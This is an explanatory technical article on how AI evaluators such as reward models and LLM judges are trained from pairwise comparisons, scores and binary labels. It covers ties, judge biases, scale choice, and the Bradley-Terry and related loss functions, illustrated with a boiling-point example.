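# Data formats for training AI evaluators: pairwise comparisons, scores and binary verdicts

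## What an evaluator learns from, and three meanings of "format"

An AI evaluator is a model trained to judge the outputs of other models. Most evaluators judge the responses of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most are themselves adapted language models. An evaluator learns from labelled examples. A person or another model reads a response and records an opinion of it, and training adjusts the evaluator until its output agrees with such opinions. The opinion may be a choice between two responses, a score on a scale, or a yes or no on whether a response meets a stated requirement. Andrei (2025), in *How to build a general purpose LLM evaluator*, reviewed the literature for the evaluation company Atla and found that developers combine all three formats and that none is universally accepted.

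### Why developers train models to judge

People cannot read everything that a training run or product test produces, so developers hand much of the reading to evaluators. The best-known use is in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, an evaluator scores each one, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards higher-scoring responses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the evaluator as a proxy for human preferences that are hard to write as a formula. The evaluator's mistakes can pass into the model, so the standard for this use is high. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for evaluators of agents that operate a computer, puts the usual working threshold at about 90% of yes-or-no verdicts correct. Its best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%.

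Evaluators also filter training data. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had language models score 15,406 candidate responses, kept the top-scoring response to each prompt, then trained a small model on the best half of those. When the scores ran from 1 to 5, models trained this way won roughly 5 to 11 more comparisons per hundred than models trained on a random selection of the same size, depending on which of four LLMs judged the comparisons.

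Other uses leave the judged model unchanged. A developer can generate several answers to one question and keep the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists this method, called best-of-N sampling, alongside RLHF and data filtering. Companies also use evaluators to test products. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for practitioners who must decide which model and prompt work best for a task. Other evaluators work live, such as the small models in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026), which are trained to judge, yes or no, whether each step an AI agent takes meets a criterion.

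These uses require different judgments. In best-of-N sampling, the evaluator has to pick the best answer, even if all of them are mediocre. When checking an agent's step, it has to decide whether that step is acceptable, usually with nothing to compare it with.

### Reward models, judges and classifiers

A *reward model* outputs a number for a response, usually to guide the training of another model. Developers typically build one by adding a small final layer to a language model, so that it produces a single number instead of predicting the next word. A *judge* is a language model that writes its evaluation as text; papers also call it "LLM-as-a-judge" or a "generative reward model". The text contains a *verdict*, which may be a choice, a score, or a yes or no, and may also contain a *critique*, a written explanation of the verdict. A *classifier* sorts responses into categories, most often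 "meets the requirement" and "does not", and may attach a probability to its answer.

The boundaries between kinds of evaluator are loose. Lambert describes an "outcome reward model" that is effectively a classifier, since it learns from answers marked correct or incorrect and outputs a probability of correctness. The step-checking models of Zangooei and colleagues write a rationale before giving a yes or no, so they combine a judge's written reasoning with a classifier's binary verdict. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes hybrids that output both a critique and a number. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) applies "reward model" even to hand-written rules with no trained model behind them, and lists "verifier" and "evaluator" as synonyms. The kinds of evaluator also tend to learn from different records. Reward models usually learn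 from conversations, and judges from conversations plus instructions for judging them and a finished judgement.

### One question, three kinds of label

Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at 2,000 metres. The right answer is about 93 °C, because air pressure falls with altitude, which lowers the boiling point. An annotator, the person or model that supplies the labels, reads three responses and labels them using pairwise comparisons, scores and binary verdicts.

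| Response | What it contains | Score, 1 to 5 | Is the temperature correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 93 °C, with an explanation of air pressure | 5 | Yes |
| C | Only "about 93 °C" | 4 | Yes |
| B | 100 °C | 1 | No |

Taking the responses two at a time, the annotator also prefers A to C, C to B, and A to B.

Each of those last three labels is a *pairwise comparison*, which marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better. Together they give the full order, A then C then B, but not how far apart the responses are in quality. "A over C" separates a full correct answer from a bare correct answer, while "C over B" separates a correct answer from a wrong one, yet the two labels look alike. The labels also don't show whether a response is good in absolute terms. If the annotator had seen only B and a fourth response claiming 150 °C, B would probably have won, and the dataset would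 then contain a wrong answer marked as preferred. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* cautions users of TRL, an open-source library for training language models, that both responses in a pair may be good or both may be bad.

Some annotation schemes recover part of the missing information. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that annotators may also declare a tie or mark how strongly they prefer one response. Without the option of a tie, annotators must pick one response even when neither is better. Malik and colleagues give the example of "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally good answers. Picking one would record a preference that the question does not justify.

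*Direct scoring*, also called direct assessment, absolute scoring or single rating, places one response on a scale. Sorting the scores of 5 for A, 4 for C and 1 for B recovers all three comparisons, and the scores also show that C is much closer to A than to B. They don't show why C lost a point for its missing explanation, or whether B scored 1 because it got the temperature wrong or because it was rude. The scores also depend on the *rubric*, the written criteria that tell an annotator what to judge and what each label means. Under a rubric that asks only for a correct and concise answer, C might also earn a 5, and the data would then no longer record a preference between A and C.

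*Binary classification* records whether one response meets a stated requirement. This label does include its reason, because the requirement is part of it. B fails on the temperature, regardless of the other responses. But the label doesn't record the difference between A and C, which both pass. A second question, "does the response explain why?", would separate them again, so how much information is lost depends on the number of requirements the annotator checks as well as on the yes-or-no form.

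Gondara and colleagues measured how often such ties occur in the verdicts of three judges, on prompts with about four candidate responses each. With accept-or-reject verdicts, two or more responses tied for first place on 77–78% of prompts. The figure was 60–66% with scores from 1 to 5, and 40–47% with scores from 0 to 100. When responses tie for first, a filter that must keep one response per prompt picks among them at random. On the 0–100 scale, the judges gave mostly multiples of five, and their use of the 101 available values was equivalent to using only 7 to 12 values equally often. These verdicts come from finished judges and are not labels for training new ones, but yes-or-no labels have the same limit because they too have only two values to divide among all the responses.

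A and C should tie if the evaluator's task is to stop wrong temperatures from reaching a user. The tie is a defect when the task is to teach a model to explain itself, because the label is then collected to record the difference between them.

### Three choices behind one word

Papers on evaluators use "format" for at least three different choices, so a reader comparing papers can easily mistake a finding about one choice for a finding about another.

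One meaning of "format" is the kind of label that annotators supply. Andrei uses the word this way when he lists pairwise comparison, direct scoring and classification as "data formats". In the boiling-point example, an annotator would write "A over C", "A: 5" or "A: correct", depending on the format.

Another choice is what the finished evaluator reads and outputs when somebody uses it. It may read A alone and return a number, which is *separate scoring*, or read A and C together and pick the better one, which is *joint comparison*. Papers call these "pointwise" and "pairwise". The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls this distinction "output format". Gondara and colleagues use "scoring format" for the kind of verdict they request from a judge. Their study varies only that request and trains no judge, so its results concern the use of judges and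 not the data that should train them. Wu uses "reward format" for whether the signal is a number, a critique or something implicit in the data, and puts the distinction between separate scoring and joint comparison under "scoring pattern".

The third choice is how a record is stored in a file. Hugging Face uses "format" only for this choice. A record in "standard" format holds plain text, and one in "conversational" format holds a list of messages, each with its sender's role. Hugging Face uses "type" for the kind of label. The comparison of A with C becomes a "preference" record with fields for the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The verdict that A has the right temperature can go into an "unpaired preference" record with the prompt, the response and the label "true". Converting either record from plain text to messages doesn't change the annotator's opinion.

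The way an example is stored can even hide which kind of label it has. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) trained a judge on all three kinds and stored each example with a preferred judgement and a rejected one. A yes-or-no question about a single response therefore had a "chosen" and a "rejected" half in its record, although nobody had compared two responses.

The words "pointwise" and "pairwise" are also ambiguous, because authors apply them to both labels and evaluators. In the "pointwise" datasets in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), each example has one output with either a human score or a correctness label. C's 4 out of 5 and C's "yes, correct" would both count as pointwise there, although one is a score and the other is a binary verdict.

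### Learning from pairs, scoring one at a time

The confusion matters most for reward models, because the most common kind learns from pairs and then scores single responses. Take the label "A over C". During training, the model scores A and C separately, each with the prompt, and never processes the two responses side by side. The training step then raises A's score relative to C's, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. After training, a developer can give the model A alone and get a score, but unlike a mark out of five, that score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses. Liu and colleagues classify the Bradley-Terry reward model as having pairwise training data and pointwise output, and *GRAM* (2025) describes it the same way.

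In 2024, Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, which tests whether an evaluator can pick the better of two responses. A reward model scores each response separately and is correct if the better one gets the higher score, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. RewardBench became the most widely used benchmark for reward models but later saturated, with the best models scoring above 95% according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

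A judge that learns to choose between two responses in one reading cannot score a response that arrives alone, as Liu and colleagues point out. It can still guide training, but more slowly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), each response's reward was its average win rate against the other responses to the same prompt, and training took roughly six times as long as with a judge that scored responses separately. Much of the extra time comes from the number of pairs, since three responses form 3 pairs and ten form 45. *RewardAnything* (2025) accordingly lists the computation for pairwise comparison as growing with the square of the number of responses.

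Developers can try to avoid this drawback by extracting a score from such a judge, for instance the probability it assigns to the word that names the winner. The results in *RRC* (2026) suggest that this loses much of the judge's advantage. With the same preference data, judges ranked responses significantly better than ordinary reward models did, but brought only marginal gains when their probabilities served as scores in reinforcement learning. *RRC* attributes this partly to the probabilities often collapsing after the judge has reasoned in writing, which makes them poor measures of how good a response is.

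An evaluator's training labels don't dictate how it is used, but it can be good at one use and poor at another. Some developers therefore train evaluators to score each response separately, even when they have only comparisons. *PaTaRM* (2025) trains a judge to write scores for single responses and rewards it when the preferred response scores higher, so the labels can be comparisons such as "A over C" and nobody has to assign A a score. Zangooei and colleagues added pairs to the yes-or-no labels used to train a judge that sees only one response at a time in use. Its average macro-F1 over six criteria rose from 87.9 to 90.4. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives the "yes" and "no" classes equal weight.

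## Collecting labels: what each question gets from people and models

Most developers of AI evaluators ask annotators for comparisons. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, common practice is to train on relative orderings and treat any scores collected as extra information. Comparisons can use a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so annotators couldn't declare a tie. Chat products often collect binary labels instead, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

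In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone. Studies that asked annotators both to compare items and to score them partly support him.

### Effort

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two questions on practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers either compared two documents or marked one against a detailed checklist that adds and deducts points. Comparing took less than half the time and recovered the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for the checklists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The gap was much smaller for individual judgements, where the document meant to be better won about 67% of the time under comparison and 54%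 under scoring. Pooling around fifty judgements per task turned that modest advantage into a nearly perfect order. A long checklist is much slower to fill in than a single mark out of five, so the time saving may not apply to simpler scores.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) timed eight people on a simple task, judging image captions, and found that comparing was not significantly faster than rating. The paper attributes this to the short task, where a rating took about ten seconds and much of that was spent reading. Participants agreed with one another more when they compared, and described comparing as more natural.

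Reading also takes most of the time when responses are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds to choose and also mark the passages they liked and disliked. Choosing alone produced one training pair. Adding the marked passages raised that to 10.4 on average, because a language model rewrote each disliked passage and the rewrite formed a new pair with the original. Once someone has read both responses carefully, answering another question takes little extra time, so a developer who can't decide between formats could ask for both. Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, for example, adds comparisons to ratings.

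When a model supplies the labels, the cost depends on the number of calls. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had GPT-3.5 label five responses per prompt, which gives five scores or ten pairs. They ran every pair in both orders and paid $600 for 46,500 comparisons and $150 for 24,600 scores.

Someone also has to write the AI judge's instructions. Ashktorab and colleagues had 15 practitioners at IBM write criteria for a judge, using both direct assessment and pairwise comparison. Seven preferred direct assessment, four preferred comparison, and four said it depended on the task. Those who preferred direct assessment valued the control, and one pointed out that comparison ranks outputs even when they are all bad. Those who preferred comparison found it easier to write one sentence than a rubric, especially for a vague criterion such as whether a summary is good.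 Reported mental load did not differ significantly between the two. Because the study covered only 15 people at one company, it is better evidence of why practitioners prefer a format than of how common each preference is.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

Asking people to score responses can produce different labels from asking them to compare responses, so a developer can't choose between the two questions on cost alone. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of responses. One group of crowd workers scored each response from 1 to 7, while another group picked the better response or called the two equal. After converting the scores into comparisons, the researchers found that the two sets of labels disagreed on about 60% of pairs.

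The two formats named opposite winners on only 14% of pairs. On another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. Some of this disagreement is between people, since different workers answered the two questions. Even among workers who all answered the comparison question, a fourth person's answer matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side said "equal". The experiment can't separate the effect of the question from this noise.

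The choice of question still affected later results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the picks by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate over an unselected response by 11.2 percentage points, and the score-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by scores, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the score-trained model 5.0. A developer who tests an evaluator with the same kind of question that produced its training labels may therefore overestimate its advantage over one trained on a different kind.

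People don't fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first answered "much better" and 58.6% where they had answered "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that asking for the strength of a preference helps identify reliable labels. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" group. Lambert notes that many reward-model projects collect the strength but discard it before training, keeping only which side was chosen.

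### Ties and "both are bad"

Annotators often decline to name a winner when they have that option. On arena-style sites, people put a question to two models and vote on the responses. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that 18.7% of these votes were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote records that neither response met the voter's standard, which a simple choice between the two doesn't show. But that standard can change. These votes became more common over time, and after accounting for changes in prompts, models and the site's interface, the paper attributes the rest of the rise to the voters.

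A tie may reflect the question more than the models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 arena questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions as on the rest, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Two models of very different ability can both give the boiling point of water, so a tie on that question doesn't show that they are equally good. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties before training their comparison model, although some training losses can use ties.

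Models handle ties differently from people. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged arena responses and called a tie, including "both poor", on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. It also had trouble identifying the ties that people had marked. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues gave four open models pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well, as confirmed by string-matching code. The models gave both responses the same score in 85–93% of cases when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2–7% when comparing them directly.

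Scores hide some real differences between responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 distinct scores and tied 67% of pairs. The reference labels had a winner for 3,662 of the tied pairs. When asked to compare these pairs directly, the judge named a winner 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy.

The two results are compatible. A model that compares two responses almost always picks a winner. Its choice is usually right when there is a real difference between them, but the dataset also records its choice as a preference when there is none.

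How much ties matter also depends on what the labels are for. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) had GPT-4o judge how well documents answered search queries. When one document was among the best and the other was only acceptable, binary labels tied 77% of the time, while comparisons matched the human order 71% of the time. But when they used the labels to rank search systems, graded labels came closer to the human-based ranking than comparisons did on all three test collections, and binary labels did so on two. Averaging over many queries probably makes up for much of the detail that each coarse label lacks.

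### Length, tone and position

A comparison draws attention to whatever differs between two responses, including differences that shouldn't affect the judgment. To measure this, Tripathi and colleagues recorded which response a model preferred, rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the model compared the two responses and 9% when it scored them separately.

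In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed all its instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them, and made only the worse one more assertive. The two larger models still identified the better response when they scored each response separately, but their accuracy fell sharply when they compared the two directly, especially when the worse response broke only one or two instructions. This answers much of the objection that a change of tone hardly affects coarse scores only because most responses get the same mark, whatever their differences. The results come from models released in 2024 that gave verdicts without first reasoning in writing, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current judges.

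Length often sways judgments, but not in every dataset. In the comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, the responses people preferred and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, and the ones GPT-3.5 preferred were slightly shorter than the ones it rejected. All the responses were capped at 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room for padding.

Position is easier to test for, because a developer can swap the responses and ask again. In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, the AI judge's verdict changed with the order in 35% of evaluations, including direct assessments, where the tool shuffled the answer options instead. A common remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments and changes what a tie means. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 tied 47.1% of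 comparisons, against 30.9% for people. The prompt let the model choose only the first or the second output, so each of its ties was a verdict that had flipped with the order, though Bansal and colleagues describe the result as hedging.

### How many points a scale needs

Developers who use direct scoring must pick a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the scores match in value as well as in order. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

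These gaps are small next to the differences between tasks. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.517 for judging open-ended chat responses. The best scale was 0–100 for the sentences and 0–10 for the chat responses, though each figure is based on only 25 items. Raters could also give fractions on every scale, so the study compares numerical ranges and doesn't show how many separate options a rater needs.

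Datasets with different scoring scales can't always be merged by rescaling the scores, because dividing a score out of 100 by 20 doesn't reliably produce the score the same model would have given out of 5. Li and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured how consistent they were across the three scales. On chat responses, the intraclass correlation was 0.868 for Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.479 for the much smaller Mistral 7B.

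### Five questions about the same 15,406 responses

Most of these studies compare two formats at a time, but Gondara and colleagues compared five. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) used each format to evaluate the same responses to 4,000 prompts. Three of the formats concern a single response: accept or reject, a score from 1 to 5, and a score from 0 to 100. The fourth, "anchored", compares each response with one fixed response to the same prompt. The fifth, a "tournament", compares every pair of responses to a prompt and scores each response by its average result. The reference was a set of existing GPT-4 scores, so "agreement" below means agreement with another model, not with people.

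| Question | Prompts with a tied top score | Effective levels | Top choice agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 1.7–2.0 | 48–51% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 3.3–4.2 | 48–58% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 7.0–9.9 | 54–62% |
| Anchored comparison | 23–67% | 2.7–3.9 | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 4–10% | 14–28 | 38–54% |

The ranges cover the three judges, and a random choice would agree with GPT-4 36% of the time.

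Ties are common under accept-or-reject because the top score is unique only when the judge accepts exactly one response to a prompt. The judges accepted very roughly half of the responses, and each prompt had about four. If each of four responses had an independent 50% chance of being accepted, exactly one would be accepted in 4 of the 16 possible outcomes, so there would be a tie 75% of the time. The observed rate is close to this.

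The "effective levels" in the table are one divided by the chance that two randomly chosen responses get the same score. On the 0–100 scale, DeepSeek gave two such responses the same score 14.3% of the time, as would a judge that used seven values equally often. It gave 70% of the responses a score of 85, 75, 45 or 65. A formula based on entropy gives 9 to 12 levels. By either measure, the 0–100 scale has two to three times as many effective levels as the 1–5 scale, although it offers twenty times as many values.

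A developer who checks such labels with the wrong statistic can miss the problem. Kendall's tau measures how far two orderings agree by counting pairs. Suppose the reference order is a, then b, then c, and a binary judge accepts a and b but rejects c. The judge orders two of the three pairs correctly (a above c, b above c) and ties the third. Tau-a divides the correct pairs, minus any reversed ones, by all the pairs:

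tau-a = (2 − 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67

Tau-b shrinks the divisor to allow for ties. The judge separates two pairs and the reference separates three, so:

tau-b = (2 − 0) / √(2 × 3) ≈ 0.82

But a filter that needs the single best response will pick *a* only half the time. The tie lowers tau-a, while tau-b largely corrects for it. On the real data, switching from one statistic to the other reversed the ranking of formats. For DeepSeek, accept-or-reject had the highest tau-b of the five formats (0.548, against 0.515 for 0–100) and the lowest tau-a (0.222, against 0.384).

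The tournament nearly eliminated ties, but its top choices agreed with GPT-4 less often than those from the 0–100 scale. Part of the reason is slot bias, a preference for whichever response the prompt lists first or second. To isolate it, Gondara and colleagues ran 500 anchored comparisons per judge in both orders, coding each verdict from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). If a judge's verdicts depend only on content, they should switch from, say, +1 to −1 when the responses trade places, and so average zero. DeepSeek and Qwen averaged −0.33, favouring the second slot, while Nemotron averaged +0.89, favouring the first. When both slots held the same response, Nemotron rated them a tie only 42.3% of the time.

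The tournament compared each pair once and always put the earlier-listed response first, so position bias accumulated. With four responses to choose from, Nemotron picked the first-listed one on 67.5% of prompts, and DeepSeek picked the last-listed one on 44.6%, where 25% would be neutral. This schedule is therefore partly responsible for the tournament's poor results, and a balanced one might do better.

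Every judge used greedy decoding, so it always output its most probable verdict. A developer with access to the probabilities could separate a response that the judge accepts with 95% confidence from one it accepts with 60%, which would break most binary ties.

To test whether these differences matter in training, Gondara and colleagues used DeepSeek's labels to select data for a small chat model, Qwen3-4B. Besides the five formats, they tried random selection and selection by length. They kept 10%, 25% or 50% of the prompts and trained three models for each combination, plus three on the full data, for a total of 66. The formats led to very different selections. At the 10% level, any two selections shared on average only 2% of their combined examples. Even so, no format beat another according to more than one of the four LLM judges.

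This doesn't show that the formats are equally good. Models trained on accept-or-reject selections did worse than those trained on 1–5 selections in all 12 combinations of judge and data size, though mostly by small margins. With 300 test prompts and three runs, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 wins per hundred comparisons or more. It also trained models to answer users rather than judge answers, so it doesn't show which labels would produce the best evaluator.

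## Training on pairwise comparisons

A label such as "A over C" says which response is better but doesn't give either one a score. To train a scoring model on such labels, a developer needs a formula that turns two scores into a prediction of which response wins, and a *loss*, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss. For the formula, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

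### From a comparison to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive strength, p. The probability that item i beats item j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

A reward model can output any number, including a negative one, so developers treat its score r as the logarithm of a strength, which makes p equal to e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(i) then leaves only the difference between the scores, as Lambert shows:

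P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j))) = σ(r(i) − r(j))

Here, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a wider gap between them moves the probability towards 0 or 1.

A good reward model should give a high probability to all the labels in the dataset together. If the labels are independent, that joint probability is the product of the separate ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign makes lower values better. The loss for one label is therefore:

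loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a partly trained reward model scores the boiling-point responses at 2.0 for A (93 °C with an explanation), 1.0 for C (93 °C alone) and −1.5 for B (100 °C).

| Label | Score gap | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| C over B | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| A over B | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

If the annotator had preferred C to A, the loss on that pair would be 1.31 instead of 0.31. Each training step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, and the size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. That probability is 0.27 for "A over C" and 0.03 for "A over B", so the pairs that affect training most are those the model scores close together or ranks incorrectly.

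When annotators rank several responses to one prompt, every two responses form a training pair. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, annotators ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Many of these pairs share a response, and Lambert reports that shuffling them into the dataset as if they were unrelated made the reward model overfit, or memorise its training examples. OpenAI instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaged their losses, so each prompt counted equally however many pairs it had.

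A developer can also train on the ranking directly. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, where each choice picks the best of the responses that are left. For the order A, C, B, the scores above give a probability of 0.72 × 0.92 = 0.66. With only two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

### Scores without a zero point

The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Scores of 12.0, 11.0 and 8.5 produce the same probabilities and losses as 2.0, 1.0 and −1.5. Two models can therefore fit the labels equally well even if one gives the wrong answer, B, a score of −1.5 and the other gives it 8.5.

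*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. If C scores 1.0 and a poem written for another prompt scores 3.0, a developer can't conclude that the poem is the better response. A single network produces both scores, so similar prompts may well end up with similar constants, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

The formula also assumes that one number per response can explain every preference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test of this assumption using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that one response beats another. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds equal the score gap, so they must add up to zero around any loop of comparisons. In the example, the log-odds are 1.0 for A over C, 2.5 for C over B, and −3.5 for B over A, which add up to zero.

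People's preferences can fail this test without being contradictory. Suppose the first two gaps were right but only 88% of people preferred A to B, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.0. The majority's order would still be A, C, B, but no three scores would reproduce all three percentages. Training would produce compromise scores, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that such scores can reverse the ranking people would give if they paid full attention. Passing the test doesn't guarantee quality either, because Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly fit a consistent habit of favouring concise answers or familiar layouts.

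### Strength of preference

The basic loss treats "A much better" and "A slightly better" as the same label. Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, used the difference by subtracting a margin, m, inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In Lambert's example, the margin m is the difference between two ratings. If A is rated 5 and B is rated 1, m is 4. The model's gap of 3.5 is smaller than this margin, so the loss on "A over B" rises from 0.03 to 0.97. For "A over C", with ratings of 5 and 4, the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the improvements diminished at larger scale.

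Another way is to multiply the whole loss by a weight, w:

loss = −w × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A weight of 4 has the same effect as counting the label four times. It raises the loss on "A over B" only from 0.03 to 0.12, because the model already predicts that label well. The margin requires a wider gap between the scores of A and B, whereas the weight increases the loss from a mistake on that pair.

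With either change, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so if a pair's label is always the same, training keeps pushing the scores apart. This is a problem when scores must stay on a fixed scale. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that scores images one at a time. When they rewarded it with a Bradley-Terry formula, the scores of preferred images drifted towards the top of the scale and those of rejected images towards the bottom, even after the judge had the order right. They replaced the formula with a fixed reward for any score that clears the other image's average by a set margin, so a wider gap earns nothing extra.

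### Ties and "slightly better"

Developers often discard comparisons without a clear winner. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), a set of ranking rules produced 3,600 comparisons, and only the 1,220 with a winner went into training. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the Llama team asked annotators for four strengths of preference but, for Llama 3, merged the two strongest and discarded the rest.

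Liu, Pan and colleagues propose a loss that can use all of these labels. They replace the choice of a winner with a number, Z, the share of people who would prefer the first response:

loss = −Z × log σ(r(1) − r(2)) − (1 − Z) × log σ(r(2) − r(1))

When Z is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For a tie, Z is 0.5 and the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on ties moves the scores closer together. If "slightly better" means a Z of 0.75, the loss is lowest at a score gap of about 1.1, where the sigmoid equals 0.75, so training stops widening the gap at that point.

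This works only if annotators know what the words mean. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. Individual annotators can misjudge the percentage as long as their answers are right on average. The paper compares this to a 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

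The size of an improvement is different from the share of people who notice it. Nearly everyone might prefer A to C because of the added explanation, but think it only slightly better. An annotator who uses "slightly better" in its ordinary sense would then record 75% even though the true share is close to 100%, and averaging over more annotators wouldn't correct the error.

The experiments avoid this problem because a large reward model supplied the labels. Liu, Pan and colleagues used its scores to calculate a preference probability for each pair. They then generated labels with two, three or five levels and trained two small models on each kind.

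| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench accuracy | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels (a winner only) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding ties. But on held-out pairs from the same dataset as the training data, accuracy differed by less than a percentage point across the four kinds of label.

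A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With 25% ties, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma but hardly changed for Llama, and higher shares gave mixed results. Training on ties alone failed completely, because a model can satisfy every such label by giving all responses the same score. These results understate the case for keeping ties, because each tie in the experiment replaced a pair with a winner, whereas a developer who has already collected ties can add them to the other pairs at no further labelling cost.

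### Replacing Bradley-Terry with a classifier

Bradley-Terry produces probabilities, but a developer who wants the best of several responses only needs their order. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, argues that a reward model therefore doesn't have to predict how often people prefer A to C, as long as it scores A higher. The paper calls this requirement *order consistency*. It is enough for choosing the best response because any transformation that preserves the order of the scores keeps the same response on top.

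In a simpler training method, the developer splits each comparison into two examples, marks one response "won" and the other "lost", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict these marks. The classifier's output before conversion to a probability serves as the score. A classifier that labels both responses correctly also ranks them correctly, so reducing its errors on single responses limits its errors on pairs.

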